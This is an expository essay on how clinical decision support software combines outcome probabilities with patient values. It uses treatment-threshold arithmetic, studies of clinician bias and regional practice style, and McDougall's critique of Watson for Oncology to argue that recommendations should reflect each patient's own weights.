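# Clinician Bias and Patient Values in Clinical Decision Support: What a System Should Minimise and What It Should Represent

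## How a clinical recommendation combines probabilities and values

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians or patients an estimate, an alert or a recommendation about a particular patient's care. Some of it applies rules that experts wrote, but much of the newer software is trained on records of what doctors did, such as whom they tested, what they prescribed and how they answered a question about a case. A system trained on doctors' decisions reproduces both their mistakes and their priorities, such as how much nausea they think a few extra months of life is worth. The mistakes should be removed, but any recommendation to treat or not to treat depends on some priority, so the question is whose priority the system should use.

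The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which clinical decision support products the agency regulates as medical devices. It counts alerts and reminders, clinical guidelines, standard sets of orders for a given condition, summaries of a patient's data and help with diagnosis as decision support. US law leaves some of this software outside device regulation if it meets four conditions. One is that the maker intends clinicians to review the basis of a recommendation for themselves and not to rely primarily on the software. That basis always includes value judgements as well as evidence.

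Clinical tools range from simple equations to large language models such as GPT-4. The equation for estimated glomerular filtration rate, a simple regression, estimates kidney function from a blood test. Doctors use the estimate to set drug doses and to judge who may have a transplant. Large language models, unlike older rule-based systems, can process free-text notes and propose possible diagnoses, according to the 2026 review *A roadmap for medical large language models*. Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024) compare the kidney equation with GPT-4 in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* and argue that human values enter both at every stage of building and use.

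Medical decision analysis, a method with roots in the 1950s, separates the probability of an outcome from its utility, a number for how good or bad that outcome is to a given person. The analyst lists the options and the possible outcomes of each, estimates the probability of each outcome, and multiplies it by the outcome's utility. The sum of these products is the option's expected utility, and the best option is the one with the highest expected utility. Yu and colleagues point out that the answer is only as good as the list of outcomes, the probabilities and the utilities.

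Researchers can estimate the probability that a drug causes bleeding by following enough patients, but to estimate utilities, such as how bad a bleed is compared with a stroke, they have to ask people. They use structured questions, such as how many years of life a person would give up to spend the rest in good health. People value outcomes differently. For example, a boy may think a possible two centimetres of height is worth two years of daily injections when his doctor does not.

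### The treatment threshold

In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out what this separation implies for a very common choice: whether to treat a patient who may or may not have a disease, when no further test is available. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate the argument. The patient will end up in one of four states: sick and treated, sick and untreated, well and treated, or well and untreated. Let B be the benefit of treating the sick, that is, the utility of being sick and treated minus the utility of being sick and untreated. Let H be the harm of treating the well, the utility of being well and untreated minus the utility of being well and treated. (Side effects that a sick patient suffers are already inside B.) If the probability of disease is p, treatment gains B with probability p and loses H with probability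 1 − p. Treating is therefore the better choice when

p × B > (1 − p) × H

Moving the terms in p to one side gives p × (B + H) > H, so the two options balance at

p* = H / (H + B)

This p* is the treatment threshold, the probability of disease above which treating is better than not treating. It depends only on the ratio of B to H, so the scale used to measure utility doesn't affect it. Pauker and Kassirer later added diagnostic tests in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), which gives two thresholds. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower one, treats without testing above the upper one, and tests in between.

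The formula does not determine B and H. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, a 2024 restatement in terms of Bayesian decision theory, requires the user to supply the cost of each combination of action and patient state. These costs may be medical, financial, psychological or social.

Two hypothetical patients, Ruth and Clara, each have a 15% chance of having the same disease and could take the same drug for it. Ruth's values give B = 9 and H = 1, so her threshold is 1/10, or 10%. Treatment is right for her because the expected gain, 0.15 × 9 = 1.35, exceeds the expected loss, 0.85 × 1 = 0.85. Clara minds the side effects more, perhaps because she plays the violin for a living and the drug can make the hands tremble. Her B is also 9, but her H is 3, so her threshold is 3/12, or 25%. Treatment is wrong for her because the expected loss, 0.85 × 3 = 2.55, exceeds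 the same expected gain of 1.35.

### Three faults

Now suppose that Ruth's doctor puts her chance of disease at 5%. That is below the 10% threshold, so Ruth goes without a treatment she should have had. She and her doctor agree completely about what matters, but the doctor's probability estimate is distorted. Good outcome data could correct it.

Clara's doctor estimates her risk correctly but, without asking her, uses H = 1, which reflects how the doctor would feel about a tremor. Because Clara's 15% risk is above the resulting 10% threshold, she receives a treatment that she has good reason not to want. The doctor has substituted their own weights for Clara's. Even a perfectly accurate risk model, used with this doctor's threshold, would repeat the error for every patient like Clara.

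Nadia has the same risk and values as Ruth but belongs to a group of people with whom the doctor takes less care. The doctor counts the benefit to her at a third of its worth, B = 3 instead of 9. This raises her threshold to 25%, so she goes untreated, where the same doctor would have treated Ruth. The doctor is weighting equal patients unequally, perhaps without ever having noticed, and may still have estimated Nadia's risk exactly.

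A model trained to predict doctors' decisions gets the same label for identical decisions made for different reasons. Suppose a hospital's records contain a patient at 15% risk who went untreated. She may be Ruth, whose doctor misjudged her risk, or she may be Nadia. She may also be Clara with a better doctor, one who asked what she wanted and acted on it, in which case there is nothing to correct. Two errors can also cancel out. If Clara's doctor had used H = 1 and also misjudged her risk as 5%, she would have gone untreated, as she would wish.

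One complication is that H usually has a probability hidden inside it. How much harm a treatment does depends on how often the side effect occurs as well as on how bad it is, and a doctor who thinks the side effect rarer than it is has a distorted probability, even though the error surfaces in H. Djulbegovic and colleagues keep the two apart in a case with real numbers. It concerns people who have had a clot in a deep vein or in the lungs, have taken a blood thinner for 6 or 12 months, and must decide whether to go on. In the EINSTEIN trial 7.1% of those who then received a placebo had another clot, against 1.3% of those who took the drug rivaroxaban, a relative reduction of about 81%. The drug added 4.8 percentage points to the risk of bleeding. Everyone in this group already has the underlying condition, so the doubt is about the next clot, and the threshold is a risk of recurrence. Going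 on with the drug is right when

(risk of another clot) × 0.81 > w × 4.8%

where w is how bad a bleed is relative to a clot. For a patient who thinks them equally bad, w is 1 and the threshold is 5.9%. Most patients rate a bleed about three quarters as bad as a clot, which lowers the threshold to 4.4%. Patients who would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot have a threshold of 0.3%. Some will accept no extra bleeding at all, and for them no risk of recurrence is high enough. The trial data are the same throughout; values alone move the threshold about twentyfold between 0.3% and 5.9%. Somebody with a 3% risk could be right to continue or right to stop.

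The calculation requires the probabilities and utilities to be independent of each other. When Djulbegovic and colleagues deliberately entered recurrent clots twice, as both the disease and the outcome to avoid, the classic formula gave a threshold of 83%, which no guideline recommends. The probabilities also come from groups of patients, and nobody knows an individual patient's true risk.

*How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014) tested whether doctors work to thresholds. It gave 41 participants, all but two of them practising physicians, written cases of suspected pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lungs) and of acute myeloid leukaemia, and varied the ratio of benefit to harm. Fewer chose to treat as the ratio fell and the threshold rose, much as the theory predicts. But the formula above fitted their choices less well than a version that also includes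 intuition and the regret a doctor expects to feel over a wrong decision, even though the survey told them at the outset the probability above which they ought to treat. The sample was small and the cases were hypothetical, so this is modest evidence. Still, it suggests that doctors' decisions partly reflect their own expected regret, and a model trained on those decisions will learn that too.

### Decisions that depend on the patient

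For some decisions, the difference between Ruth's values and Clara's hardly matters. Children should have the standard vaccines, for example, because the benefit is so large and the risk so low that any plausible weights lead to the same recommendation. John Wennberg, who pioneered the study of regional differences in medical care, called this effective care. He distinguished it from preference-sensitive care, where there is more than one medically reasonable option and the best choice depends on the patient's values. In the terms used above, the patient's risk in these cases lies between the thresholds that different reasonable people would hold.

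*Medical care epidemiology and unwarranted variation* (Goodman and Goodman, 2017) recounts the history of the prostate surgery studies that gave rise to the idea. In the early 1980s, the rate at which American urologists operated on benign enlargement of the prostate varied greatly from region to region. The urologists held different theories about what the operation achieved, and patients usually followed their advice. Later studies found that surgery made urination easier and less frequent but caused far more incontinence and sexual dysfunction than the profession had realised. On average, patients' preferences favoured fewer operations than surgeons were performing. Two of the faults were present. Urologists underestimated the rates of side effects, and most decisions rested on the utilities that the urologist attached to the results rather than the patient's own.

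*Dual equipoise shared decision making*, a 2009 article, describes preference-sensitive care as care for which there is no available evidence that one treatment is superior. The prostate case suggests that this description is too narrow. Better evidence there showed men the trade-offs they faced without establishing a superior treatment, which made the choice more clearly theirs. Goodman and Goodman conclude that such an operation has no single right rate; the right rate for a population is the one its informed patients would choose on average.

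Wennberg's work grew into *The Dartmouth Atlas of Health Care*, which maps these differences across the United States. According to the Atlas, where no option is clearly superior, variation in care often reflects physicians' preferences rather than those of informed patients. Such a local habit is usually called practice style, a leaning towards more or less intensive treatment that neither the evidence nor the patient's condition explains. Software trained on one region's records would learn that region's style as though it were medical knowledge.

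Most of this literature recommends shared decision-making as the remedy: the clinician brings evidence, the patient brings values, and they decide together. In *Shared Decision Making*, Elwyn, Frosch and colleagues (2012) divide it into three steps: the clinician makes sure the patient knows there is a choice, describes the options, and then helps the patient work out what matters most and decide. *From consultation to choice* summarises a 2017 revision that begins instead with an invitation to work as a team. In both versions the goal is an informed preference. Patients often have no settled view of a health state they have never experienced, and their first reaction may change once they understand what each option involves. Elwyn and colleagues cite 86 randomised trials in which patients gained knowledge and confidence and, in many situations, chose more conservative treatment once informed.

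A doctor who shares a decision with a patient has to understand the benefits, harms and trade-offs well enough to explain them. Gundersen and Bærøe (2022) argue in *The Future Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* that an opaque system makes this hard. They also discuss the ethicist Rosalind McDougall's warning that patients can lose their own value judgements if a system's design fixes the values in advance. A tool with B = 9 and H = 1 built in gives Clara the recommendation that suits Ruth, no matter how well it predicts disease.

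Medical ethics explains why the faults are wrongs to the patient and not just inefficiencies. It usually starts from four principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress popularised in 1979. McCormick's *Principles of Bioethics* explains them for clinicians. Respect for autonomy means letting a capable patient make an informed and voluntary choice. Beneficence is the duty to benefit the patient, and nonmaleficence is the duty not to cause harm, by act or by omission. Justice requires, among other things, that equals receive equal treatment. Nadia's complaint is about justice and Clara's is about autonomy. Ruth's case falls under beneficence, because she missed a benefit that her doctor owed her.

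None of the four principles outranks the others. Doctors have to weigh them case by case, and McCormick reports the philosopher Bernard Gert's objection that there is no agreed method for doing so. Some of the conflicts, though, depend on whose utilities define a benefit. If Clara's doctor measures benefit by the doctor's own weights, beneficence conflicts with autonomy, because Clara is refusing something good for her. The conflict disappears if the doctor uses Clara's weights, since the treatment is then not a benefit.

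## What counts as clinician bias

Of the doctors who treated Ruth, Clara and Nadia, most people would call only Nadia's biased. A statistician would call Ruth's doctor biased, for putting a 15% risk at 5%. The philosopher Thomas Kelly's definition of bias covers both uses, and Waters and Honenberger (2025) apply it to AI systems in *AI biases as asymmetries*. Under this definition, a bias is a violation of a symmetry standard that matters in the context. A symmetry standard requires two things to match. For example, heads should come up as often as tails, equally sick patients should get equal care, and an estimate should agree with the truth.

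The mention of symmetry keeps the definition from covering too much. Danks and London proposed in 2017 that bias is simply deviation from a standard. Waters and Honenberger object that every crime would then be a bias, because it deviates from the standard of lawful behaviour.

Bias in Kelly's sense is often harmless and sometimes necessary. Hospital records show more prostate cancer in men than in women, and a dataset that evened this out would be wrong. Any program that learns from examples needs a way to choose among the many generalisations that fit those examples equally well, such as a leaning towards simple ones. Without it, the program couldn't predict anything new. Preferences are asymmetries too, so a system that favoured no outcome over another couldn't recommend anything.

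Waters and Honenberger give three reasons for objecting to a bias. It may represent the world inaccurately (an error bias), distribute resources or attention unfairly (an unfair inequality bias), or depart from a valid ideal of how to reach a conclusion, such as the rules of probability (a process bias). A single bias can be objectionable for more than one of these reasons.

Ruth's doctor has an error bias and Nadia's has an unfair inequality bias. Clara's doctor is harder to classify, having got the medical facts right and singled nobody out, since the doctor would have used H = 1 for any patient. The mistake was procedural, because the doctor never asked Clara. Waters and Honenberger’s process ideals are mostly those of logic and probability, but they also include an organisation's own rules. Their example is a food charity that resolves to rank applications by severity of need and then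 puts some neighbourhoods last regardless of need. The duty to ask the patient seems to be a rule of that kind. If the doctor had guessed Clara's H wrongly, there would also be an error bias about Clara.

In medicine, it is convenient to use "bias" only for objectionable influences. A clinician bias is then a systematic influence that makes a clinician's judgement depart from a standard of accuracy, fairness or proper procedure.

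### Prejudice and systematic error

People who speak of racial or gender bias usually mean unfair treatment that comes from prejudice. The symmetry account includes such treatment but doesn't require hostility, so it fits Nadia's case. It also counts a hospital's extra attention to high-risk patients as a bias, though most people would call that good medicine. The word itself matters little, but anyone who reports a bias has to say which two things failed to match and why they should have matched.

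Even calling a system "unfair" requires saying by which measure. Three common measures of fairness are whether a system treats the same proportion of each group, whether it makes mistakes at the same rate in each group, and whether its scores predict equally well in each group. In many cases, no system can satisfy all three at once.

In statistics, bias is the systematic part of error and variance is the random part. The average squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance. Suppose Ruth's true risk is 15%. One doctor always estimates it at 13%, which gives a bias of 2 percentage points, no variance and an average squared error of 4. Another estimates it at 5% on half of all days and 25% on the others. Those estimates average 15%, so this doctor has no statistical bias, but the variance is 100. Ruth's treatment threshold is 10%, so the first doctor always treats her despite the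 slight bias, while the second treats her only half the time.

So inconsistency can harm patients without being a bias, and a little bias can be worth having if it makes judgements more consistent. Waters and Honenberger add that the bias has to be in a suitable direction, since a badly chosen one adds more error than it removes, and that a model with less bias and less variance would be better still.

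Bias in the statistical sense also requires a true value to measure against. Ruth's risk has one, at least in principle. The only true value for Clara's H is how much she minds the tremor, so a statistician can call her doctor's weights biased only after accepting Clara's weights as the target.

### Anchoring, and the defence of shortcuts

Psychologists use "cognitive bias" for habits of thought that depart from logic or probability. A well-known one is anchoring, which *Significance testing as perverse probabilistic reasoning* describes as keeping a revised probability too close to its starting point. Suppose a patient has a 15% chance of a clot in the lungs, and a new finding is three times as likely in people with a clot as in people without one. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by three, from 15 to 85 up to 45 to 85, which is a probability of about 35%. A doctor who has already settled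 on another diagnosis may move only to 20%. Faulty reasoning has made that estimate too low, and the patient may miss a treatment as a result.

*Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) looked for anchoring bias in emergency departments. It covered 108,019 patients with congestive heart failure, according to the urgent care journal JUCM. All arrived short of breath, which either heart failure or a blood clot in the lungs can cause. The notes staff made on arrival mentioned heart failure for some patients and only breathlessness for others. Patients whose notes mentioned heart failure were a third less likely to be tested for a clot, RT Magazine's *Bias may affect testing for pulmonary embolism* reports. Yet clots turned up equally often in both groups over the next 30 days, so doctors seem to have had as much reason to test one group as the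 other.

The study was observational, though. JournalFeed's *Anchoring does triage information bias our workup* points out that nobody knows why staff wrote "heart failure" for some patients, and it was probably not at random. In one group, 43.6% of patients had previously been admitted for worsening heart failure, compared with 25.5% in the other. Some of the tests the researchers counted also have other uses. Part of the gap may therefore reflect sensible judgements about different patients.

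That possibility underlies a general objection, that much of what psychologists call bias is really expertise. An experienced doctor can't work through every diagnosis for every patient. *Judgement and Decision Making in Clinical and Return-to-Sports Decision Making*, a narrative review, accepts that anchoring on early features can give fast and probably accurate judgements in a busy clinic. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* notes that an anchor can also improve an estimate, as when a doctor starts from the true frequency of a disease. Waters and Honenberger go further and cite work suggesting that simple rules can be more accurate than fuller reasoning, as well as faster, particularly when new cases differ a lot from the ones a person learned on.

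The objection is right about some shortcuts, and we can use outcomes to tell which. A one-third drop in testing among patients whose notes mentioned heart failure would have looked like skill if clots had been a third rarer in that group, but they were equally common, so it looks like a mistake. Experts' confidence is a poor substitute for checking outcomes. A meta-analysis of 136 studies in clinical psychology and medicine, quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Modifying physician practice with protocols, a very well written paper*, found that algorithms matched or outperformed the experts, mainly because the algorithms were more consistent.

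The defence is also limited. A shortcut is useful because it saves time or helps when information is scarce, so software with plenty of data and no time pressure may not need it. Accuracy can justify a shortcut about facts, but not one about what a patient values. A doctor can judge Clara's disease quickly and correctly without finding out how much she minds a tremor.

### Beliefs about groups of patients

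To isolate prejudice, researchers can show doctors patients who differ only in the group they belong to. Sara Arber and colleagues did this in 2006 with a video simulation of patients who might have coronary heart disease. *Physician Beliefs and Patient Preferences* (Cutler, Skinner and colleagues, 2019) cites the experiment for its finding that doctors' decisions about follow-up visits differed significantly by the patient's sex but not by race or income. Because this finding covers one decision about one disease, it is weak evidence that race doesn't affect other decisions. The difference by sex doesn't prove prejudice by itself, because if heart disease is less common among women than men of a given age, a lower estimate of a woman's risk may be accurate. The difference in decisions reflects an error bias if doctors exaggerate the difference in risk, and an unfair inequality bias if they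 take less trouble over a woman than over a man at the same risk, as Nadia's doctor did.

Clinicians' low estimates of quality of life with a disability can involve all three faults. Iezzoni, Rao and colleagues surveyed 714 practising US physicians for *Physicians' Perceptions of People With Disability and Their Health Care* (2021), and 82.4% said that people with significant disability have a worse quality of life than people without. But when Albrecht and Devlieger interviewed people with serious and persistent disabilities for *The Disability Paradox* (1999), 54.3% described their own quality of life as good or excellent.

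The two figures don't contradict each other outright, since a life can be good and still be worse than it would have been. But a doctor treating a wheelchair user with pneumonia, who might need a ventilator, may assume that her life is poor and so set B, the benefit of saving it, too low. If she rates her life highly, the doctor is wrong about her. By using that estimate without asking her, the doctor also replaces her weights with their own. And if a patient who walks would get the ventilator at the same odds of recovery and she would not, the doctor is treating her unfairly.

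The utility that counts is the patient's own, and she has experience of the life in question. Even if people with disabilities rate their lives too highly because they have adapted and lowered their expectations, that doesn't make the doctor's rating right. The survey measured general attitudes, however, not how often they change a treatment.

### Money and specialty

The way doctors are paid can affect their judgement even when the patient is the same. Under fee-for-service, an insurer pays for each procedure; under bundled payment, it pays one sum for the whole episode. *Physicians' financial incentives and treatment choices in heart attack management* (2015) estimates that switching from fee-for-service to bundled payment would change the treatment of 20% of heart attack patients, make care considerably more conservative and cut physician costs by 27%. These projections come from a statistical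 model that compares patients across insurance plans, so they depend on the plans having similar patients and doctors. A fee isn't evidence of what a patient needs or wants, so its influence is a process bias. It can become an error bias if doctors come to believe that the procedures that pay well are better for patients.

Only 9% of the doctors Cutler and colleagues surveyed said that they had sometimes or frequently intervened on a patient in the past year because of their practice's finances, while 39% said they had done so because of malpractice worries. Self-reports probably understate the effect of money, since doctors may not notice it or want to admit it.

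Specialists also tend to favour the treatment they provide. *Comparison of Recommendations by Urologists and Radiation Oncologists* (Fowler, McNaughton Collins and colleagues, 2000) reports a survey of both specialties about treating men with prostate cancer that had not spread and a life expectancy of more than ten years. Of the urologists, who perform surgery, 93% preferred it, while 72% of the radiation oncologists thought surgery and radiotherapy equivalent. Both groups had the same published evidence, so either at least one group misjudged it or the two groups weighed the side effects differently. Misjudging the evidence would be an error bias, while the difference in weighing side effects would be a process bias if the specialists' weights, rather than the patient's, determined the choice of treatment.

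### Cowboys and comforters

The fullest attempt to measure practice style is the 2019 study by Cutler and colleagues. In 2014, Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, spent nearly twice as much per person in some regions as in others, even after adjustment for prices. Patients in the expensive regions might want more care, or their doctors might favour giving it. Insurance claims can't distinguish these explanations because they record only the care given. Cutler and colleagues therefore used surveys that had asked both patients and doctors about hypothetical cases.

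The doctors, 598 cardiologists and 967 primary care physicians, read about two patients, aged 75 and 85, whose heart failure was so severe that they had symptoms at rest. Both were already on maximum medication, and up to half of such patients die within a year. Guidelines recommended discussing palliative care, which aims at comfort, and ruled out the more invasive treatments on offer. Even so, 62% of cardiologists would recommend an implanted defibrillator for the 75-year-old at least most of the time, and only 29% would raise palliative care that often.

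Cutler and colleagues called cardiologists "cowboys" if they would recommend at least one intensive treatment for each patient at least most of the time, and "comforters" if they would discuss palliative care with both patients that often. Primary care physicians saw only the 85-year-old's case, so their labels depend on that case alone. About a quarter of each profession were cowboys. Comforters made up 27% of the cardiologists and 44% of the primary care physicians, and a few doctors were both. Cutler and colleagues also asked how soon the doctors would see a patient with a stable condition again, and 21% of cardiologists chose a shorter interval than the guidelines' minimum of four months.

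The other survey included 2,882 Medicare patients. If they had new chest pain, 73% said they would want a test that their doctor thought unnecessary. They also said whether they would go on a respirator to live another week or month, and whether they would take drugs that eased their last days but might shorten them.

The surveys had enough answers from both doctors and patients in 74 regions, which hold about half of the Medicare population. Across these regions, the shares of doctors who were cowboys and comforters accounted for 36% of the variation in spending over patients' last two years of life. Including doctors' follow-up habits raised the figure to 62%. Adding all the patients' answers raised it only to 66%, and those answers on their own accounted for 20%. A region with 15 percentage points more cowboys spent about 12% more. But total Medicare spending was lower where more patients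 preferred comfort.

Cutler and colleagues tested whether cowboys are better at procedures and right to do more of them, using data on 560,392 heart attack patients in 137 regions. In regions with more cowboys, spending in the year after the attack was higher, but patients were no more likely to survive the year. They were also no more likely to get a stent on the day of admission, when trials show the greatest benefit.

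Cutler and colleagues then estimated how spending in the same regions would change if there were no cowboys, every doctor were a comforter, and follow-up visits matched the guidelines. End-of-life spending would fall by 35%, spending after heart attacks by 12% and overall Medicare spending by up to 12%. They attribute these differences to physician beliefs that neither clinical evidence nor patients' preferences support, and they call the calculation conjectural.

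Payment, type of practice and the other characteristics in the survey explained at most 16% of the differences among individual doctors, and Cutler and colleagues infer that the rest reflects beliefs about what treatments achieve. A doctor who recommends the defibrillator may overrate it, which is an error bias, or may know the odds and think any chance of longer life worth taking, which is the mistake Clara's doctor made. The 35% also includes the effect of turning every doctor into a comforter, and a doctor who never mentions palliative care has failed to offer a choice, whatever he or she believes about defibrillators. The figure therefore includes both errors of fact and failures to consult the patient, in unknown proportions.

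### How far the finding holds

Sheiner (2014) had already argued that other explanations fit the regional differences in spending better than practice style does. One worry is that doctors in unhealthy places are used to sick patients and answer questions about hypothetical patients with them in mind. Cutler and colleagues reply that doctors in the poorest regions were, if anything, less likely to ask for an early return visit. They add that the defibrillator would be wrong for the 75-year-old in any region, and that Medicare refuses to pay for it in such cases. They concede that the patient survey may measure wishes less precisely than the doctor survey measures habits, which would make patients' wishes look less important than they are.

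Patients who move to a new region offer a different test, because they change doctors but keep their health and preferences. Using data on Medicare patients who moved, Finkelstein, Gentzkow and Williams, in *Sources of Geographic Variation in Health Care*, attribute 40–50% of the regional variation to patients. This need not contradict Cutler and colleagues, because the estimate combines patients' health with their preferences, and sicker people use more care whatever they prefer.

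Badinski, Finkelstein and colleagues (2024), in *Geographic Variation in Healthcare Utilization*, also studied doctors who moved. These doctors' use of care shifted about 40% of the way towards the new region's average, so they kept much of their old habit. The study concludes that doctors account for at least a third of the variation. Two-fifths of that third comes from some regions having more specialists, so practice style in the strict sense accounts for about a fifth of the total variation. The study's estimates are higher in regions where more doctors gave aggressive answers to Cutler and colleagues' survey, which supports the survey as a measure. For cardiologists, however, place explained more of the variation than the individual doctor, who explained little, possibly because a cardiologist's practice depends on the local facilities. Some of what looks like a cardiologist's belief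 may therefore be an effect of the hospital.

In the closest thing to a replication, *Physician Practice Preferences and Healthcare Expenditures*, Clemens, Léger and colleagues (2024) matched the same doctors' answers to the records of heart attack patients with commercial insurance. The links with spending and the amount of care were much weaker than in Medicare, and the prices insurers pay appeared to play an important part. The 35% and 12% are best read as rough estimates for older Americans under fee-for-service Medicare, and there is little reason to apply them to younger patients or other ways of paying for care.

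## Patient values and the case for treating them as inputs

Doctors who substitute their own weights for a patient's often do so in good faith, because they think they already know what the patient wants. Finding out is hard because patients can express what they want in several forms, which may contradict each other.

Frank is a hypothetical 70-year-old with stable angina, chest pain that comes on with effort because the arteries to the heart have narrowed. One of his values is being able to keep looking after his wife, which matters more to him than anything else. His goals, the results he wants from treatment, are to avoid a heart attack and stay out of hospital. His preference, a choice among the particular options, is for a stent, a small tube that holds an artery open. His utilities in this example are losses of 40 points for a heart attack, 4 for his present chest pain, and 5 for the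 procedure, including its risks and time in hospital.

In stable angina, a stent relieves pain without lowering the risk of a heart attack, but Frank believes it would cut his risk by 8 percentage points. If he were right, the stent would be worth 0.08 × 40 = 3.2 points for avoiding heart attacks and 4 for relieving pain. The total of 7.2 would outweigh the 5 points he would lose to its downsides, but the actual gain of 4 does not. Frank's preference conflicts with his own goals because he is mistaken about a fact. *Patients' Preferences Matter* (Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn, 2012), a report for the British health think tank the King's Fund, cites research in which 88% of patients with his condition made the same mistake.

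*Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (2012), the same authors' summary for doctors, advises a doctor in this position to point out the inconsistency and encourage the patient to think again. Frank might then drop the idea of a stent. He might also reply that the pain frightens him more than he had admitted and should count for 8 points, in which case his preference was right and the utilities were wrong. The conflict shows that the preference or the utilities need correcting, but not which, so neither a doctor nor a program can resolve it by always trusting one over the other.

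### How well clinicians read their patients

Mulley and colleagues use the term "preference diagnosis" for a doctor's inference about what a patient would choose if fully informed. They call a wrong inference a preference misdiagnosis, and describe it as silent because it usually goes unnoticed. In their example, Susan, a 78-year-old with heart failure, has a breast removed for cancer because her surgeon insists. She then learns that a friend chose hormone treatment instead, expecting it to slow the cancer enough that she would die of something else first. Susan regrets the operation but never speaks of it again, so there is no inquiry, as there would have been if the hospital had mixed up her biopsy with another patient's.

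"Stop the Silent Misdiagnosis" reports that doctors believed 71% of breast cancer patients rated keeping the breast as a top priority, but only 7% of patients did. Doctors also believed that living as long as possible was a top priority for 96% of patients considering chemotherapy, but it was for only 59%.

Both comparisons come from *Development of instruments to measure the quality of breast cancer treatment decisions* (Lee, Dominik and colleagues, 2010), a study that Mulley co-authored and that set out to build a questionnaire. *Decision Making About Breast Cancer Treatment* (Lee, Levin and Sepucha, 2008), a conference abstract, appears to describe the same survey. Fourteen providers and 15 breast cancer survivors answered about surgery. They rated a list of facts and values by their importance to patients' decisions, then picked the three most important. The 71% figure matches 10 of the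 14 providers, and the 7% figure matches one of the 15 survivors. Another 27 providers and 17 patients answered about drug treatment after surgery, where 96% matches 26 of the providers and 59% matches 10 of the patients.

The 71% and the 7% probably describe 29 people, and "a top priority" probably means one of three rather than the first. Chance would rarely produce so wide a gap, even in groups this small, but with only one patient in 15, the true share could be as high as about 30%. The survivors were also looking back on decisions they had already made, and the providers were not describing these particular women. The survey supports a looser claim, that the two groups disagree about what matters. They gave different ratings to four of the eight values relevant to surgery. On breast reconstruction, 77% of patients but only 28% of providers thought it very or extremely important to avoid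 a prosthesis.

Doctors can misjudge what patients in general want and still give most of them treatment that suits their own goals. In *The Quality of Decisions About Breast Cancer Surgery*, 90.9% of patients had treatment that matched their goals. The figure was 82.8% for women whose goals favoured mastectomy, the removal of the whole breast, and 93.7% for those whose goals favoured lumpectomy, which removes only the tumour and some tissue around it. Of the patients, 86.1% said their providers had mentioned the advantages of lumpectomy, and 50.4% said they had mentioned those of mastectomy. We would expect this pattern if doctors overestimate how much women want to keep the breast. But the overestimate harms a minority of patients, and a much smaller one than the gap between 71% and 7% suggests.

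### What patients choose once they know more

Mulley and colleagues also emphasise a figure from prostate surgery, which gave rise to the idea of preference-sensitive care. Once men with benign prostate disease understood the risk of sexual dysfunction, 40% fewer preferred surgery. The figure comes from a 1995 observational study by Wagner and colleagues, so something other than the information may explain part of the drop. A footnote in the King's Fund report mentions two later trials, both too small to be conclusive. One, in 1997, found the same 40% reduction, but the other, in Britain in 2001, found that more of the informed men chose surgery. The 40% is therefore a weak estimate of how much being informed changes men's choices.

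Evidence from other conditions is better. Many of these studies used a patient decision aid, which is a leaflet, video or program that explains the options and their likely results and often helps patients work out what matters to them. In a British randomised trial of women with abnormal bleeding from the womb, 38% of those who received an aid and an interview about their preferences had surgery, compared with 48% of the control group. In a Toronto trial of patients with stable angina, Frank's condition, an aid reduced preference for surgery or an artery-opening procedure from 75% to 58% of patients.

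Patients in a study of back pain seem to have responded to the facts about their own condition, which is evidence against the idea that such aids merely frighten people away from operations. Among patients with a herniated disc, which tends to get better without surgery, the share choosing an operation fell from 47% to 32% once they were informed. It rose from 29% to 39% among patients with spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal canal that tends not to get better by itself.

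A changed choice doesn't necessarily fit the patient's values better. *Which eligible breast conservation patients choose mastectomy* (2011) addresses this more directly, following 125 women who could have had either breast conservation or mastectomy and who used a decision aid. Of these women, 98% understood that the two operations offer the same chance of survival, and 35% chose mastectomy. Those who chose it differed clearly from the others in how much importance they gave to keeping the breast, avoiding radiation, and removing the breast for peace of mind. So informed women did choose in line with their values, although the study can't show that the aid was the reason.

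Reviews are more cautious than the best single studies. Mulley and colleagues cite a 2011 review by Cochrane, which pools medical trials, in which demand for major elective surgery fell by 20% across 11 trials once patients were well informed. Mulley declared royalties from a distributor of decision aids. The confidence patients gain from being informed is poor evidence of benefit, since Frank was confident about his stent. For newer tools that use AI, *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* finds grounds for "cautious interest" but no general proof of benefit. It describes one systematic review of 39 publications too varied to yield a combined estimate. In another, of 26 studies, patients often found the tools useful, while clinicians worried about outdated information, omitted risk factors and bias.

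### McDougall's argument and Watson for Oncology

Software that copies doctors' recommendations copies their wrong guesses about patients too. Rosalind McDougall's warning about values fixed in advance concerns a further danger, in software that ranks treatments. The argument in McDougall (2019), *Computer knows best?*, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Ranking treatments for a patient requires a judgement about which results matter and how much.
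2. Watson for Oncology, a program IBM sold to cancer doctors, made this judgement in the same way for everyone and did not present it as a judgement.
3. When software fixes and hides values like this, those values take the place of the patient's own.
4. So software that recommends treatments should be value-flexible: its ranking should be able to change with the individual patient's values.

Watson took a patient's details from the medical record and prompted the doctor to check them. It drew on more than 300 journals and 200 textbooks, and on training by oncologists at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center. It then sorted treatments into green (recommended), amber (for consideration) and red (not recommended), and ranked them by disease-free survival (how long patients live without the cancer returning).

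To see why such a ranking contains a value judgement, suppose that Clara, the violinist, has cancer and can choose between two courses of chemotherapy. After five years, 60% of patients who have course A are alive and free of disease, compared with 55% for course B. Course A leaves 30% of patients with lasting numbness in the hands, and course B leaves 5%. Disease-free survival puts A first. Now let w be how bad the numbness is relative to the cancer returning. A is the better choice only if

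5% > w × 25%

that is, if w is below 0.2. Clara would lose her living, so her w might be 0.5, which makes B better for her. Ordering the list by disease-free survival alone has the same effect as setting w to zero. Hardly any patient would agree that numb hands don't matter at all. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* makes a similar point about Watson's three categories: since courses of chemotherapy can trade longevity against comfort, sorting them into recommended and not recommended is already a value judgement. McDougall's first premise is secure.

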